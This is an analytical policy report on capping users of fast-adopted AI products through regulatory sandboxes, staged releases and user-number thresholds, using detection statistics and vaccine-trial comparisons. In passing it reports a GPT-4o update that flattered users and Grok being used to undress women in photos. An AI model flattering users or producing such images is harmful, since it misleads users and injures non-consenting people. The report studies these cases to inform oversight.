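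Wiz security researchers found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats. DeepSeek closed it soon after they reported it. A sandbox test with ordinary customers would probably have missed this flaw, because customers don't scan a company's servers. The Garante didn't need a trial to learn where the data went, because it could read that in DeepSeek's own policy.

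A company that denies that a country's law applies to it is unlikely to volunteer for that country's sandbox. Italy's data protection law allowed the Garante to act against DeepSeek within days, without the company's agreement. After the Garante's order, anyone could still download R1 and run it elsewhere, because DeepSeek had published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

DeepSeek cooperated more with South Korea. It suspended new downloads of its app there on 15 February, on the data protection regulator's recommendation, and admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law. It brought the app back on 28 April after changing its privacy terms. People who had already installed the app could keep using it in the meantime, so for ten weeks Korea had something like a cap on users, imposed after the launch and set at the number DeepSeek already had.

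### Staged releases run by companies

In a staged release, a company opens a product to larger and larger groups of users on its own schedule. This is the closest thing to a working cap on the number of people using a fast-adopted AI product, and several companies used it in 2026.

Dots, OpenAI's rival to Meta's Muse, are agents that can browse the web, send emails and make purchases for their user. OpenAI launched them on 29 September 2026 for Pro and Business Premium subscribers outside the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*). Dots must ask the user before sensitive actions such as changing a password or permanently deleting data. On 2 December, nine weeks after the launch, OpenAI opened them to those countries and to $20-a-month subscribers. The cheapest plan that included them had previously cost $100 a month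 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

OpenAI gave two reasons for the order of release. It wanted to make Dots more reliable by working with Pro users, whom it described as eager early adopters, and it needed to reduce the computing cost before serving more people. Only the first reason relates to safety. The second would have delayed wider release even if Dots had been perfectly safe, and would no longer limit it once computing became cheaper.

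Price is also an odd way to choose test subjects. The FCA worried that cautious people would stay out of a trial that asked for their consent. A $100-a-month plan keeps out nearly everyone except enthusiasts, who are probably better than most at noticing when an agent has misunderstood them. The people most likely to give an agent their bank login and not check what it does join in the later stages, when the company has already decided the product is ready.

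Regulators may learn more when a company leaves whole regions out of a launch. Forlini suggested that strict privacy law might be why Europe had to wait, though OpenAI did not give that reason. European authorities had nine weeks to watch Dots in use elsewhere, and they can do the same with Muse while Meta offers it only in the United States and Canada. They would have to rely on press reports and complaints, which are much thinner evidence than a sandbox firm's data, but they would not have to persuade anyone to join a scheme.

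Companies also sometimes hold back whole models, even when a rival is ahead. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns less than a day before it launched Dots, which ran on the older GPT-6 Astra. But the stages of a release can also be very short. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that OpenAI opened GPT-6 Astra to selected cybersecurity and enterprise customers on 3 September. One day later, the model was already reaching Business and Pro subscribers, according to Hall's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

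The AI company Anthropic was more cautious with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. In April 2026 it gave access to about 50 organisations so they could repair their systems before other companies released equally capable models. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). By then, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

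Anthropic chose the partners, the entry requirements and the date of each expansion, though it consulted the US government and others before the June expansion. It also holds most of the evidence. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which covers the current version, customers must by default let the company keep their data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. In a sandbox, the regulator would agree the cap and receive the results. Anthropic's arrangement is faster and involves people who understand the model well, but outsiders depend on what the company decides to publish.

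To reach the general public, Anthropic sold a second version of the same underlying model, called Claude Fable, with safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on national security grounds. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer because it saw no other way to comply immediately. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government's letter had given no details, that the government seemed to be worried about a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, and that other public models could do the same things. The government later lifted the controls.

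That order took effect within hours, on a model that Anthropic said had reached hundreds of millions of people, so governments can sometimes act quickly. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected to the lack of process and wanted a statute with fair, transparent procedures and a basis in technical facts. A sandbox would at least have given both sides an agreed test and a record of its results to argue over.

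Two weeks later the government took part in a staged release. OpenAI announced on 26 June in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that, at the government's request, it would first release the model to a small group of trusted partners, and that it had told the government who they were. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) cited a report that the administration was approving customers case by case. If so, officials controlled how many customers got access. OpenAI's account would leave that choice with the company. OpenAI did not say that the government would see how the partners used the model.

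OpenAI accepted this as a short-term step but objected to it as a long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users and network defenders. An executive order President Trump signed earlier that month asked agencies to set up a framework for voluntary government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before wider release, according to Fortune (2026). Thirty days is much closer to the industry's pace than Larkfield's forty weeks. Because officials rather than customers do the testing, it is better suited to dangers that experts can look for, such as skill at hacking, than to faults like sycophancy.

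### Duties that begin at a user threshold

A sandbox puts its strictest limits on a product while few people use it and lifts them as the product gains users. The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms and search engines, instead puts its strictest duties on services that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

Platforms and search engines must publish their average user numbers at least every six months. When a service passes the user threshold, the European Commission can designate it as "very large", and extra duties apply four months later. The company must assess each year how its service might spread illegal content or harm users' rights and health, reduce the risks it finds, pay for an independent audit, and give regulators and approved researchers access to data. The Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide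 annual turnover. Because these duties are mandatory, they cover the firms with the least reason to enter a sandbox.

They arrive late, however. A service that passed 45 million users just after publishing its numbers might not publish again for almost six months. If the Commission designated it the day it published, the company would have four more months to prepare. The total of about ten months is slightly longer than Larkfield took to get through the FCA's sandbox. The Commission can shorten the wait by asking for newer figures.

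ChatGPT's search feature shows how coarse the count can be. OpenAI reported an average of 41.3 million monthly users in the EU for the six months to March 2025, just under the threshold. For the next six months it reported 120.4 million, more than two and a half times the threshold. In January 2026 the Commission was still considering whether to designate the feature.

Many AI products may never meet the test. Even if all of Muse's 10 million accounts were in Europe, they would be less than a quarter of the threshold, but an agent that can spend its users' money could do a lot of damage at that size. The law's definitions cover services that spread users' content to the public or search the web, so they may not cover a chatbot that only holds private conversations.

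The threshold works better for a company that is already above it. The Commission designated X a very large platform in April 2023, and the law requires such platforms to assess risks before introducing a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. When the Commission opened its Grok case in January 2026, it asked, among other things, whether X had done this assessment before launch. If Meta put Muse inside Facebook or Instagram in Europe, the same duty would probably apply from the first day, whereas a separate Muse app would start with no users counted toward the threshold.

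This was the closest any law in the three cases came to requiring a check before release, but it did not keep Grok's feature off the network. X had to judge its own risks, and the Commission could punish a poor assessment only afterwards, which is a slow process. The Commission opened its first case against X under the Act in December 2023 and did not issue the first fine, of €120 million, until December 2025.

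Lawmakers can set a lower user threshold. A California law passed in 2024 applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users, and requires their makers to mark the images, video and audio the systems produce and to offer a free tool for detecting them. Muse had three million weekly users within 23 days. A low threshold covers a product sooner, but it also covers more small companies. It suits duties that a firm can prepare before it knows whether anyone will want its product, such as labelling images, but a full audit is much harder to have ready by the third week.

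## What a capped trial can detect, and how fast a cap can rise

A smaller cap reduces the number of people a faulty product can hurt, but it also makes the fault harder to detect because fewer people use the product. Simple arithmetic shows how large this conflict is and how far a regulator can ease it by raising the cap in steps.

### How quickly a cap fills

CNA reported that Muse gained more than 10 million accounts in a month and a half. If sign-ups were steady over 45 days, 10 million accounts would be about 222,000 a day, or 9,300 an hour. At that rate, Arizona's cap of 10,000 consumers would fill in about 65 minutes.

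Real sign-ups are uneven. At Muse's slower early pace, the cap would have taken six to nine hours to fill. Threads, Meta's social network, had more than 4.3 million US downloads on its first day, according to Sunil. At that pace, the cap would fill in under four minutes. No regulator could react in that time, so the company's software would have to close sign-ups automatically.

A cap that fills quickly helps the regulator by providing a full test group on the first day, whereas some firms in the FCA's sandbox struggled to find enough customers. The delay comes afterwards, while people outside the cap wait for access.

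The cap also has to distinguish accounts from active users. According to EconoTimes, Sensor Tower put Muse's seven-day retention in the United States at 30%, so a test that began with 10,000 new accounts might have about 3,000 users a week later. At that rate, a regulator that wants to observe 10,000 regular users may need to admit more than 30,000 accounts. The number of active users also depends on how use is defined. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* distinguishes more than 4 million people who used the agent in some way each week from the roughly 3 million who gave it at least one prompt.

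### The rule of three

If a test with 10,000 users ends without serious harm to anyone, the product may be safe or the users may have been lucky. In 1983, Hanley and Lippman-Hand gave doctors a quick way to judge such a result, known as the rule of three. If none of n people suffers a harm, one can be 95% confident that the risk is at most 3 in n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) derives the rule for surgeons in a few steps.

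Call the chance that the harm strikes any one user r. That user then escapes with probability 1 − r. If one user's luck has no effect on another's, the chance that all n users escape is 1 − r multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − r)ⁿ. The higher the risk, the less likely a clean test becomes. The rule looks for the risk at which a clean test would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

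If a trial with more than about 30 users produces no cases, the regulator can rule out with 95% confidence any risk above r, which is very close to 3/n, where n is the number of users. At a risk of 3/n, the trial would produce three cases on average and have about a 5% chance of producing none. At any higher risk, that chance would be smaller.

For Larkfield's 400 customers, the limit is 3 in 400, or about 1 in 133. With 10,000 users it is 3 in 10,000. If 100 million people later use the product, up to 30,000 of them could suffer the harm.

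A harm that strikes 1 user in 100,000 would affect about 1,000 people among 100 million users. In a trial capped at 10,000 users, there is about a 90% chance that no one would experience it (0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.90). The regulator would need about 300,000 users for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

| Users in the test | Highest risk that a clean test allows | People affected at that risk among 100 million | Chance of seeing at least one case of a 1-in-100,000 harm |
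|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 in 133 | 750,000 | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 30,000 | 10% |
| 17,500 (Arizona's higher cap) | 1 in 5,833 | About 17,000 | 16% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,333 | 3,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 95% |
| 1 million | 1 in 333,333 | 300 | Over 99.9% |

The third column gives a worst case, and the likely figure is lower. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest 2/(5n) as a best estimate after a clean test of n users. For 10,000 users that is 1 in 25,000, or 4,000 people among 100 million. A regulator comparing two products would do better with this estimate, since the rule of three makes the less-tested product look more dangerous. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining the test result with existing knowledge of similar cases. That would help much more with a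 fifth automated investment adviser than with the first agent that can spend its users' money.

The rule of three also assumes that somebody notices and records every case. If only one in ten affected users reports the harm, a test with 10,000 people can detect no more than a test with 1,000 in which every case is reported, and the worst case among 100 million rises to 300,000 people. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for drug companies, *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005), warns that routine monitoring can entirely miss effects that patients don't readily report, such as the sexual side effects of antidepressants, and recommends asking about them directly. People who have become too dependent on a chatbot may be just as unlikely to complain, especially if they enjoy using it.

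Drug regulators have accepted these limits for decades. FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), a guideline that the EU, Japan and the United States share, covers medicines for long-term use against conditions that don't threaten life. Under it, regulators expect about 1,500 people to take such a drug before approval. They expect the trials to measure short-term harms that affect about 1% of patients, but not harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000, and they rely on monitoring after approval to find the rest. By that standard 10,000 users is a large trial, although drug trials follow their patients far more closely than most companies follow their customers.

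### What small trials do well

Small trials are good at finding common faults. If a fault affects 1 user in 100, a test with 300 people has a 95% chance of including at least one case, and a test with Larkfield's 400 customers has a 98% chance. A test with 10,000 people would include about a hundred cases, enough to show who is most at risk and whether a repair has worked.

A trial can sometimes detect rarer faults than its cap on users suggests. A fault such as an invented fact may occur more or less at random across conversations, whoever the user is, so the formula should use the number of conversations. If 10,000 people have twenty conversations each, the trial produces 200,000 conversations. If a person or a program checks them all, the regulator has about an 86% chance of seeing at least one case of a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations.

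Even a large trial can miss a common harm if nobody measures it. One percent of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 was 5 million people, enough to reveal a harm as rare as 1 in 1.7 million. The flattery introduced by OpenAI's GPT-4o update was common enough to appear in a trial of a few hundred people. OpenAI tested the update on real users and still released it, because none of its release tests measured flattery.

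### Telling a harm from a coincidence

The rule of three applies when there are no cases. Often there are a few, and the regulator has to decide whether the product caused them.

This happened with RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. The concern was intussusception, a rare condition in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), reports that across 27 trials of several candidate vaccines, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed the condition, compared with 1 of 4,633 who did not get one, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the vaccines had not affected the risk, chance alone would have produced a split at least that uneven about two times in five.

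The United States licensed the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield in 1998. Monitoring after the launch linked it to about one extra case of intussusception, a bowel obstruction, for every 10,000 infants vaccinated, and its maker withdrew it in October 1999. The trials had been about the size of Arizona's cap. They included some cases, but too few to tell whether the vaccine had caused them, because the condition also occurs without it.

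Many of the harms that people worry about with chatbots are common anyway. Some users of any popular product will lose money, quarrel with their families or go through a mental health crisis. Under the FDA's 2005 guidance, a regulator can treat an event that almost never happens by itself as a warning without a comparison group, but needs one for events that are fairly common. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of 1,250 patients, the number its planners thought they could recruit within two years. By the rule of three, finding no liver trouble among them would have put the true rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the planners expected 16 cases even without the drug, so they added a comparison group of similar size.

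Once a capped AI test is full, its waiting list of people who also want the product could serve as a ready comparison group. If the company admits people from the list at random and asks everyone on it the same questions, the regulator can compare those who got in with those still waiting. The comparison lasts only as long as the waiting does, and people on the list may use a rival's chatbot in the meantime.

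### Raising the cap in steps

No fixed cap suits a product on both its first day and its hundredth. A regulator could start at 10,000 users and raise the cap each time a review finds no serious problem. Reaching 100 million users would then take four tenfold increases or fourteen doublings, and the total time would depend on how often the reviews take place.

| Schedule | Time to reach 10 million users | Time to reach 100 million users |
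|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every week | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Doubling every week | 10 weeks | 14 weeks |
| Tenfold every month | 3 months | 4 months |
| Doubling every month | 10 months | 14 months |
| Actual growth without a cap | About 6 weeks (Muse) | About 2 months (ChatGPT) |

The weekly tenfold schedule would have held Muse back for only about three weeks, after which the cap would have been above the number of people who wanted the product. With weekly doubling, Meta would have had 80,000 users on the day OpenAI launched its rival agent, three weeks after Muse. Muse was actually approaching 5 million downloads by then. Monthly reviews are the closest to current practice, since Arizona gives its attorney general thirty days to answer a request for a higher cap. With monthly doubling, ChatGPT would have needed more than a year to reach the size it reached in two months.

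Raising a cap in stages limits how many people can be harmed before anyone notices. Suppose a stage with n users ends without a case. By the rule of three, the risk could still be as high as 3/n. At that risk, a tenfold increase would add 9n users and harm about 27 of them, while a doubling would add n users and harm about three. These numbers are the same whether the stage had 10,000 users or 10 million, because n cancels out. A company that went straight from 10,000 users to 100 million could harm about 30,000 people.

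Raising the cap in steps also makes rarer harms detectable. A harm that affects 1 user in 100,000 would probably not appear among the first 10,000 people. The expected number of cases is one at 100,000 users and about ten at a million, so the regulator would almost certainly have seen the harm by the third week of the weekly tenfold schedule. Without a cap, about 1,000 people would have suffered it by the time the product reached 100 million users. This holds only if the harm appears within days of use and the company reports it promptly.

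After RotaShield, the drug company Merck ran a trial of this type because it needed to show that its own rotavirus vaccine did not cause the same bowel condition. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes the design. Merck would enrol at least 60,000 infants, half of them on a placebo, and then add groups of 10,000 up to a maximum of 100,000 until the results met a target fixed in advance. Throughout the trial, an independent board compared the number of cases among vaccinated and placebo infants. The board could recommend stopping if the vaccinated infants' share of cases exceeded a limit Merck had also set in advance.

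Merck's statisticians simulated the trial to test these rules. A harmless vaccine would pass in 94% of simulated trials and wrongly trigger a stop in the rest. A vaccine that multiplied the risk by six would almost certainly trigger a stop, and one with the pattern of harm found after RotaShield's launch would do so 85% to 91% of the time.

An AI regulator could copy most of this. Before the test starts, the regulator and the company would agree which harms count, how the company will look for them, how many cases will freeze the cap and who makes that decision. Fixing the number in advance matters because it will be harder to stop a product that a million people already like. The regulator would also need to guard against false alarms. If each review had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a perfectly safe product would have a 19% chance of at least one during four reviews and a 51%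 chance during fourteen. Raising the cap in smaller steps exposes fewer people but creates more chances for a false alarm. A freeze should therefore lead to a quick investigation rather than automatically end the test.

The vaccine trial is less encouraging about speed. It lasted four years and involved about 70,000 infants at more than 500 sites in 11 countries. Staff contacted the families 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose and completed the safety follow-up for more than 99.9% of the infants. A chatbot company can enrol 70,000 people in an afternoon and question them automatically, but it can't easily learn what happens to them after they close the app.

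This trial found no increased risk, and regulators licensed the vaccine. But according to *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine*, later studies in the United States, Australia, England, Mexico and Brazil found 1 to 6 extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 infants given this vaccine or a similar one. About 35,000 infants received the vaccine in the trial, so the expected number of extra cases among them was at most about two. The vaccine was still worth having, because rotavirus puts so many children in hospital, but only monitoring after the launch could measure its remaining risk.

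### What the arithmetic leaves out

The calculations assume that every user faces the same fixed risk, that any harm appears during the test, and that it affects only that user. Fast-adopted AI products break each of these assumptions.

Some harms take months to appear. The 1995 drug guideline notes that most side effects first appear within a few months but some may take more than six, so it asks companies to follow at least 100 people for a year. On the weekly tenfold schedule, 100 million people could be using a product that nobody outside the company had used for more than four weeks. If a harm took three months to develop, all of them would have started using the product before the first group showed any sign of it. With monthly doubling, only 80,000 people would have access after three months. The right interval between reviews therefore depends on how quickly the feared harm develops,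 which a regulator may have to guess. The regulator can at least require the company to keep following the first 10,000 users after the cap has risen.

A regulator who surveys only users will miss harm to non-users. When people used Grok to undress women in photographs, the victims were not the ones using it, and the users got what they asked for. The number of victims also depended on how many pictures each user made, so a cap on users would have limited the harm only loosely. A test plan can cover non-users by giving them a way to complain and by having someone inspect the product's output.

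Deliberate misuse is hard to find in a small test because few people attempt it. If 1 user in 100,000 would try to use an agent for fraud, a test with 10,000 people has about a 10% chance of including one of them, and that person may behave well while a regulator is watching. Misuse also violates the assumption that users act independently, because one person can post a trick online and thousands can copy it the next day. Having experts attack the product is a better way to look for misuse, and they can do it before any customer has access.

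People who volunteer for a trial differ from those who use the product later. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, warn that people who are unusually health-conscious, or whose earlier treatments have failed, may be more likely to volunteer for a drug study, so the results may not apply to the general population. People who join an AI test in its first hour are probably young, confident with technology and quick to spot a mistake.

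Suppose a fault harms 1 in 500 elderly users and nobody else, and that elderly people will eventually make up a tenth of all users. A representative trial of 10,000 people would include 1,000 elderly people and have an 86% chance of revealing the fault. If the trial instead enrolled 10,000 early adopters, only 1% of them elderly, the chance would fall to 18%. The FDA's 2005 guidance asks drug companies to include the very old and people with other illnesses in trials for this reason. A regulator could ask an AI company to reserve trial places for the groups most likely to be harmed, though that means deliberately exposing them first.

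Product updates weaken the evidence a trial has already gathered. OpenAI gave GPT-4o a major update about every ten weeks. A fourteen-week climb to 100 million users would include at least one such update, and a fourteen-month climb about six. If the regulator sent the product back to 10,000 users after every major change, a cap that doubled weekly would reach only about 10 million before the next update. Keeping the old cap and testing each update on a rising share of existing users would be more practical. The regulator would then have to decide which changes are large enough to need a test, and OpenAI's experience suggests that even the company may not know.

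Finally, some harms occur only when many people use a product, so a small trial cannot reveal them, however carefully the regulator watches it. Tina Herbing, a Copenhagen lawyer interviewed in *AI and regulatory sandboxes* (Hodge, 2026), said that the small size and fixed timeframes of most sandboxes often keep companies from learning how a product will perform with many more users. If Larkfield's program tells 400 customers to sell a fund on the same morning, the price hardly moves. If it tells 4 million, their selling may push the price down and lose them all money, even though the advice was sound for each of them separately.

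## How many firms apply and are admitted

A cap can protect users only if the company behind the product joins the sandbox. Regulators have counted applicants since 2016, and most of the numbers are small. The few programmes that attracted firms help explain why the other numbers are so low.

### Britain

In the first year of the FCA's sandbox, 146 firms applied. The FCA reported in 2017 that it had accepted 50 of them and that 41 had tested a product or were testing one. The other nine accepted firms never started testing, in some cases because they could not reach agreement with a partner they needed.

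The FCA (2026) gave the later figures in reply to a freedom of information request. Its new table lists 55 acceptances for that first year instead of 50, so the totals may be off by a few.

| Period | Applications | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven cohorts, July 2016 to June 2021 | 501 | 166 | 33% |
| After the last cohort, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
| 2023 | 51 | 4 | 8% |
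| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

The table does not cover January to March 2024, when the FCA received at most 43 applications and accepted at most four firms. By March 2026 it had therefore accepted 202 to 206 firms from 823 to 866 applications, an average of about 21 firms a year.

The FCA accepted about 33 firms a year while it admitted them in groups, but has accepted about eight a year since it began taking applications at any time. Part of this fall may be due to how the FCA counts firms, because it adds a firm to its published list only when the firm starts testing, and some applications may still have been awaiting a decision.

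Applications then rose 173% in 2025/26, according to the FCA's *Theme 4*, a page of performance figures, yet the regulator accepted two fewer firms than the year before. It attributed the lower acceptance rate to the number of applications and to some firms using its other support services. If staffing mainly limits the number of places, a rush of AI companies would lengthen queues and add hardly any supervised tests. But a rush of weak applications would also produce these figures.

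AI is already the most common technology among applicants. It accounted for 32% of the same year's applications, or about 45, according to the FCA's *DI-M01*. If they succeeded at the average rate, four or five AI firms were admitted. These firms were probably small, since the FCA reports that 87% of the firms that applied to the sandbox or its advice service in 2025 were start-ups with fewer than ten employees. Far more AI firms applied to the Supercharged Sandbox, which offers data and computing power and involves no customers. It received 132 applications in its first year and admitted 23 firms.

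Acceptance figures also overstate how much testing takes place. The FCA's review of its first ten years of innovation services found that 44% of the wholesale firms (those that don't serve ordinary consumers) accepted into the sandbox tested their product. The figure was only 25% among accepted firms that wanted to turn shares in investment funds into digital tokens. The FCA's percentages imply that about 55 applications from this second group led to 16 or 17 acceptances and about four tests.

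### From application to first customer

If the FCA meets its targets, a firm that already has the licence it needs could start testing 14 to 19 weeks after applying.

Larkfield would also need restricted authorisation. An earlier version of the FCA's application page listed 6 to 12 months for that step. The current page gives no figure, and the FCA says there that the time depends on the quality of the application. If the step took 6 to 12 months, Larkfield would serve its first customer roughly 8 to 15 months after applying and finish a six-month test after 14 to 21 months, compared with the forty weeks estimated without this step.

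### Singapore

MAS, Singapore's financial regulator, has admitted far fewer firms than the FCA. In October 2025 its chairman told parliament that it had accepted 19 since 2016, about two a year (*Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Question On Statistics*, reprinted by Mondo Visione, 2025). Fifteen of the 19 went on to get a full licence, and one of those later closed. The high share that got licences may be because MAS chooses firms that were likely to get one anyway.

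MAS had approved nobody for Sandbox Plus, the track it opened in 2022 for early adopters of a technology, because most applicants proposed something that already existed in Singapore. So all 19 firms must have come through the original sandbox or Sandbox Express. Each of those two tracks had admitted four firms by November 2021, according to *How Regulatory Sandbox Programs Can Promote Technological Innovation and Consumer Welfare* (Nabil, 2022), a paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that favours lighter regulation.

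Four firms is a small number for Sandbox Express, which had been open for about two years. It covers only a few activities, so it never had many possible applicants, and its promise of a decision within 21 days attracted few of them. The median wait for a decision across all MAS sandbox applications is about three months, including the time firms take to answer questions.

Admitting few firms can also be a good sign. OpenGov Asia reported an early update on the scheme from Ong Ye Kung, a Singaporean minister, who said that MAS had received more than 30 applications and had told half of the applicants that they could launch without a sandbox. Ong called this encouraging because it meant that people could start a business without special permission. A regulator with clear and permissive rules might have an empty sandbox because firms don't need it.

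### The United States

American programmes had the opposite problem from the FCA's, with plenty of places but hardly any firms to fill them. By November 2021, the sandboxes of Arizona, Hawaii, West Virginia and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that protects borrowers and bank customers, had admitted 31 firms in total. Twelve other programmes in Nabil's table, some for insurance or property, had admitted none. Wyoming's two financial sandboxes had been open since January 2020 without admitting a firm. Over the same years, Hong Kong's central bank had admitted 223 firms and South Korea 118.

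Even the figure of 31 may make the programmes look more successful than they were. The Pew Charitable Trusts reported in June 2021 that ten firms had taken part in Arizona's sandbox since 2018 and that none was enrolled at the time. The official in charge did not know whether all ten had completed their tests, and neither the state nor the firms had published any results. One of the ten, BrightFi, tested a banking app on a small group that included its own employees. It later dropped its plan for a consumer bank and sold its software to existing banks. Its managers valued the introductions to bankers and regulators more than the lighter rules.

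Nevada had room for 26 firms between 2020 and 2022 and, as far as the records show, admitted none. By September 2021 the Nevada Department of Business and Industry had received one application, which it rejected because the product was outside its remit. In 2022 it refused a second applicant, a company that wanted to install payment terminals for foreign tourists. The company had left a question blank, not signed a required statement, proposed transfers above the legal limit and never answered requests for more information. Three other firms made enquiries that year but did not apply. The department's power to approve applications lapsed at the end of 2022, with no tests under way.

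The federal programme did little better. In May 2022 the CFPB concluded that its sandbox and no-action letters had been ineffective. It also said that some firms had publicly claimed benefits the bureau had never given them.

Two sandboxes in Utah differ widely in participation. The state's supreme court runs one for legal services, which lets firms do work that professional rules would otherwise forbid. It had 48 participants in early 2023. Utah's general sandbox, open to any industry, had two participants and three applicants waiting, and had granted exemptions only from obscure parts of state law.

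| Programme | Date of count | Firms admitted | What entry allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, legal services | Early 2023 | 48 | Legal work that professional rules forbid |
| Singapore, all MAS sandboxes | October 2025 | 19 | Financial services with some requirements relaxed |
| Hawaii, digital currency | November 2021 | 16 | Cryptocurrency business without a state licence |
| Arizona, finance | November 2021 | 11 | Financial services without a state licence |
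| CFPB | November 2021 | 3 | Some protection from one federal agency |
| Utah, general | Early 2023 | 2 | Exemptions from minor state rules |
| West Virginia, finance | November 2021 | 1 | Financial services without a state licence |
| Wyoming, finance (two programmes) | November 2021 | 0 | Waiver of state rules that block a product |
| Nevada, finance | End of 2022 | 0 | Financial services without a state licence |

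### Why so few firms apply

The Nevada department offered six reasons for the low numbers across the states. Some firms don't want any regulator watching them. Regulators worry about consumers, many proposals fall outside a sandbox's remit, and some applicants have no clear business plan. Paperwork puts firms off, and many decide that an ordinary licence is worth more than a temporary waiver. All six are plausible, but Nevada had too few applicants to show which mattered most, so comparing programmes is more useful.

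The department also blamed the limits it set on money transfers. They were one reason it refused the payment company, although the unsigned form would probably have been enough to refuse it. Arizona set similar limits and still admitted 11 firms, so tight limits probably deter some applicants but don't explain why a programme has no firms.

Market size is a more popular explanation, but it doesn't easily account for the differences between states. Financial technology firms usually want customers in all fifty, so a test in one may not be worth the trouble. Yet Hawaii, one of the smaller states, admitted the most financial firms. Florida has about fifteen times as many people and had admitted none, though its sandbox had opened only that year.

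In RealClearPolicy's *State Lawmakers Need to Make Regulatory Sandboxes a Success*, Nabil attributed much of the low participation to rules that require a firm to have premises in the state. Wyoming and West Virginia had such rules, whereas Arizona and Hawaii did not. These four states fit the explanation, but the CFPB had no such rule and attracted only three firms. Removing the requirement might help a programme that firms already want to join.

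The waivers' limited value explains more of the application record. A state can waive only its own rules, and most American financial regulation is federal, as Nabil points out. The CFPB's programmes were not much more attractive to firms, because it cannot waive other agencies' rules and joining could bring extra scrutiny.

Firms joined sandboxes where a waiver removed a real barrier. Before Hawaii opened its sandbox, its licensing rules made it too expensive for cryptocurrency trading platforms to do business there. River Financial, a bitcoin trading app, joined the sandbox, and a manager at the firm told the Pew Charitable Trusts that it probably could not have operated in Hawaii otherwise. The firm did not join the sandboxes in Arizona, Florida, Utah and Wyoming, where it was doing business legally without them.

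Utah's legal sandbox fits this explanation too. Without it, most participants could not have offered their services, and the court that granted permission also made the rules. Comparing it with the general sandbox is a little unfair because the legal one is older, but it already had 31 participants in September 2021, the year after it opened.

A financial start-up may also find it easier to avoid the licensing rules by selling its software to a licensed bank, as BrightFi did, and leaving the regulated work to the bank. An AI company can often do the same by supplying a model to a hospital or law firm.

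### Joining sandboxes together

If a small market deters firms, regulators could combine their markets. A lawyer quoted by the Pew Charitable Trusts wanted states to link their sandboxes and reach a firmer understanding with federal agencies. Nabil recommends agreements under which a firm admitted to one programme is also admitted to another.

Financial regulators have tried something similar between countries. The Global Financial Innovation Network, an international group co-founded by the FCA, opened applications in October 2020 for tests that would run in several jurisdictions. Allen reports that 38 firms applied, nine passed the assessment and two reached a live test. By 2025 the network had not run a second round. Every applicant had to meet the entry criteria of each jurisdiction where it wanted to test. The trial took place during the pandemic, which probably made it harder, but the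 result still counts against joint testing without mutual recognition (an arrangement in which regulators accept one another's decisions).

The EU's AI Act provides for mutual recognition, but only one of the 27 member states had a working AI sandbox in May 2026, when negotiators agreed to postpone the deadline for opening them by a year, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*. Unlike the American figures, this one measures how slowly governments opened the programmes, so it can't yet be used to tell how many companies want to join.

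### Firms that can launch without a waiver

Like River Financial outside Hawaii, the maker of a general-purpose chatbot has nothing to gain from a waiver. A Louisiana state senator made the same point about cryptocurrency when a colleague proposed a sandbox. He held up his phone and said anyone could already buy cryptocurrency. The bill failed in committee. On this record, a voluntary sandbox that offers only waivers will probably attract few applications from the companies whose products spread fastest.

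If such a company did apply, it might not get in. Of the applicants the FCA rejected in 2025/26, 59% were turned down at least partly because they had not shown a need for support. This test is a sensible way to ration a free service, but it excludes companies that can manage without the regulator, however many customers they have. A regulator that wanted to supervise fast-adopted products would have to drop or reverse the test.

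AI products that do licensed work face the kind of barrier that drew many firms into Utah's legal sandbox, and Utah's AI office already has a queue of proposals. Some of these products could grow quickly once they had permission, and a sandbox would cover them before they grew.

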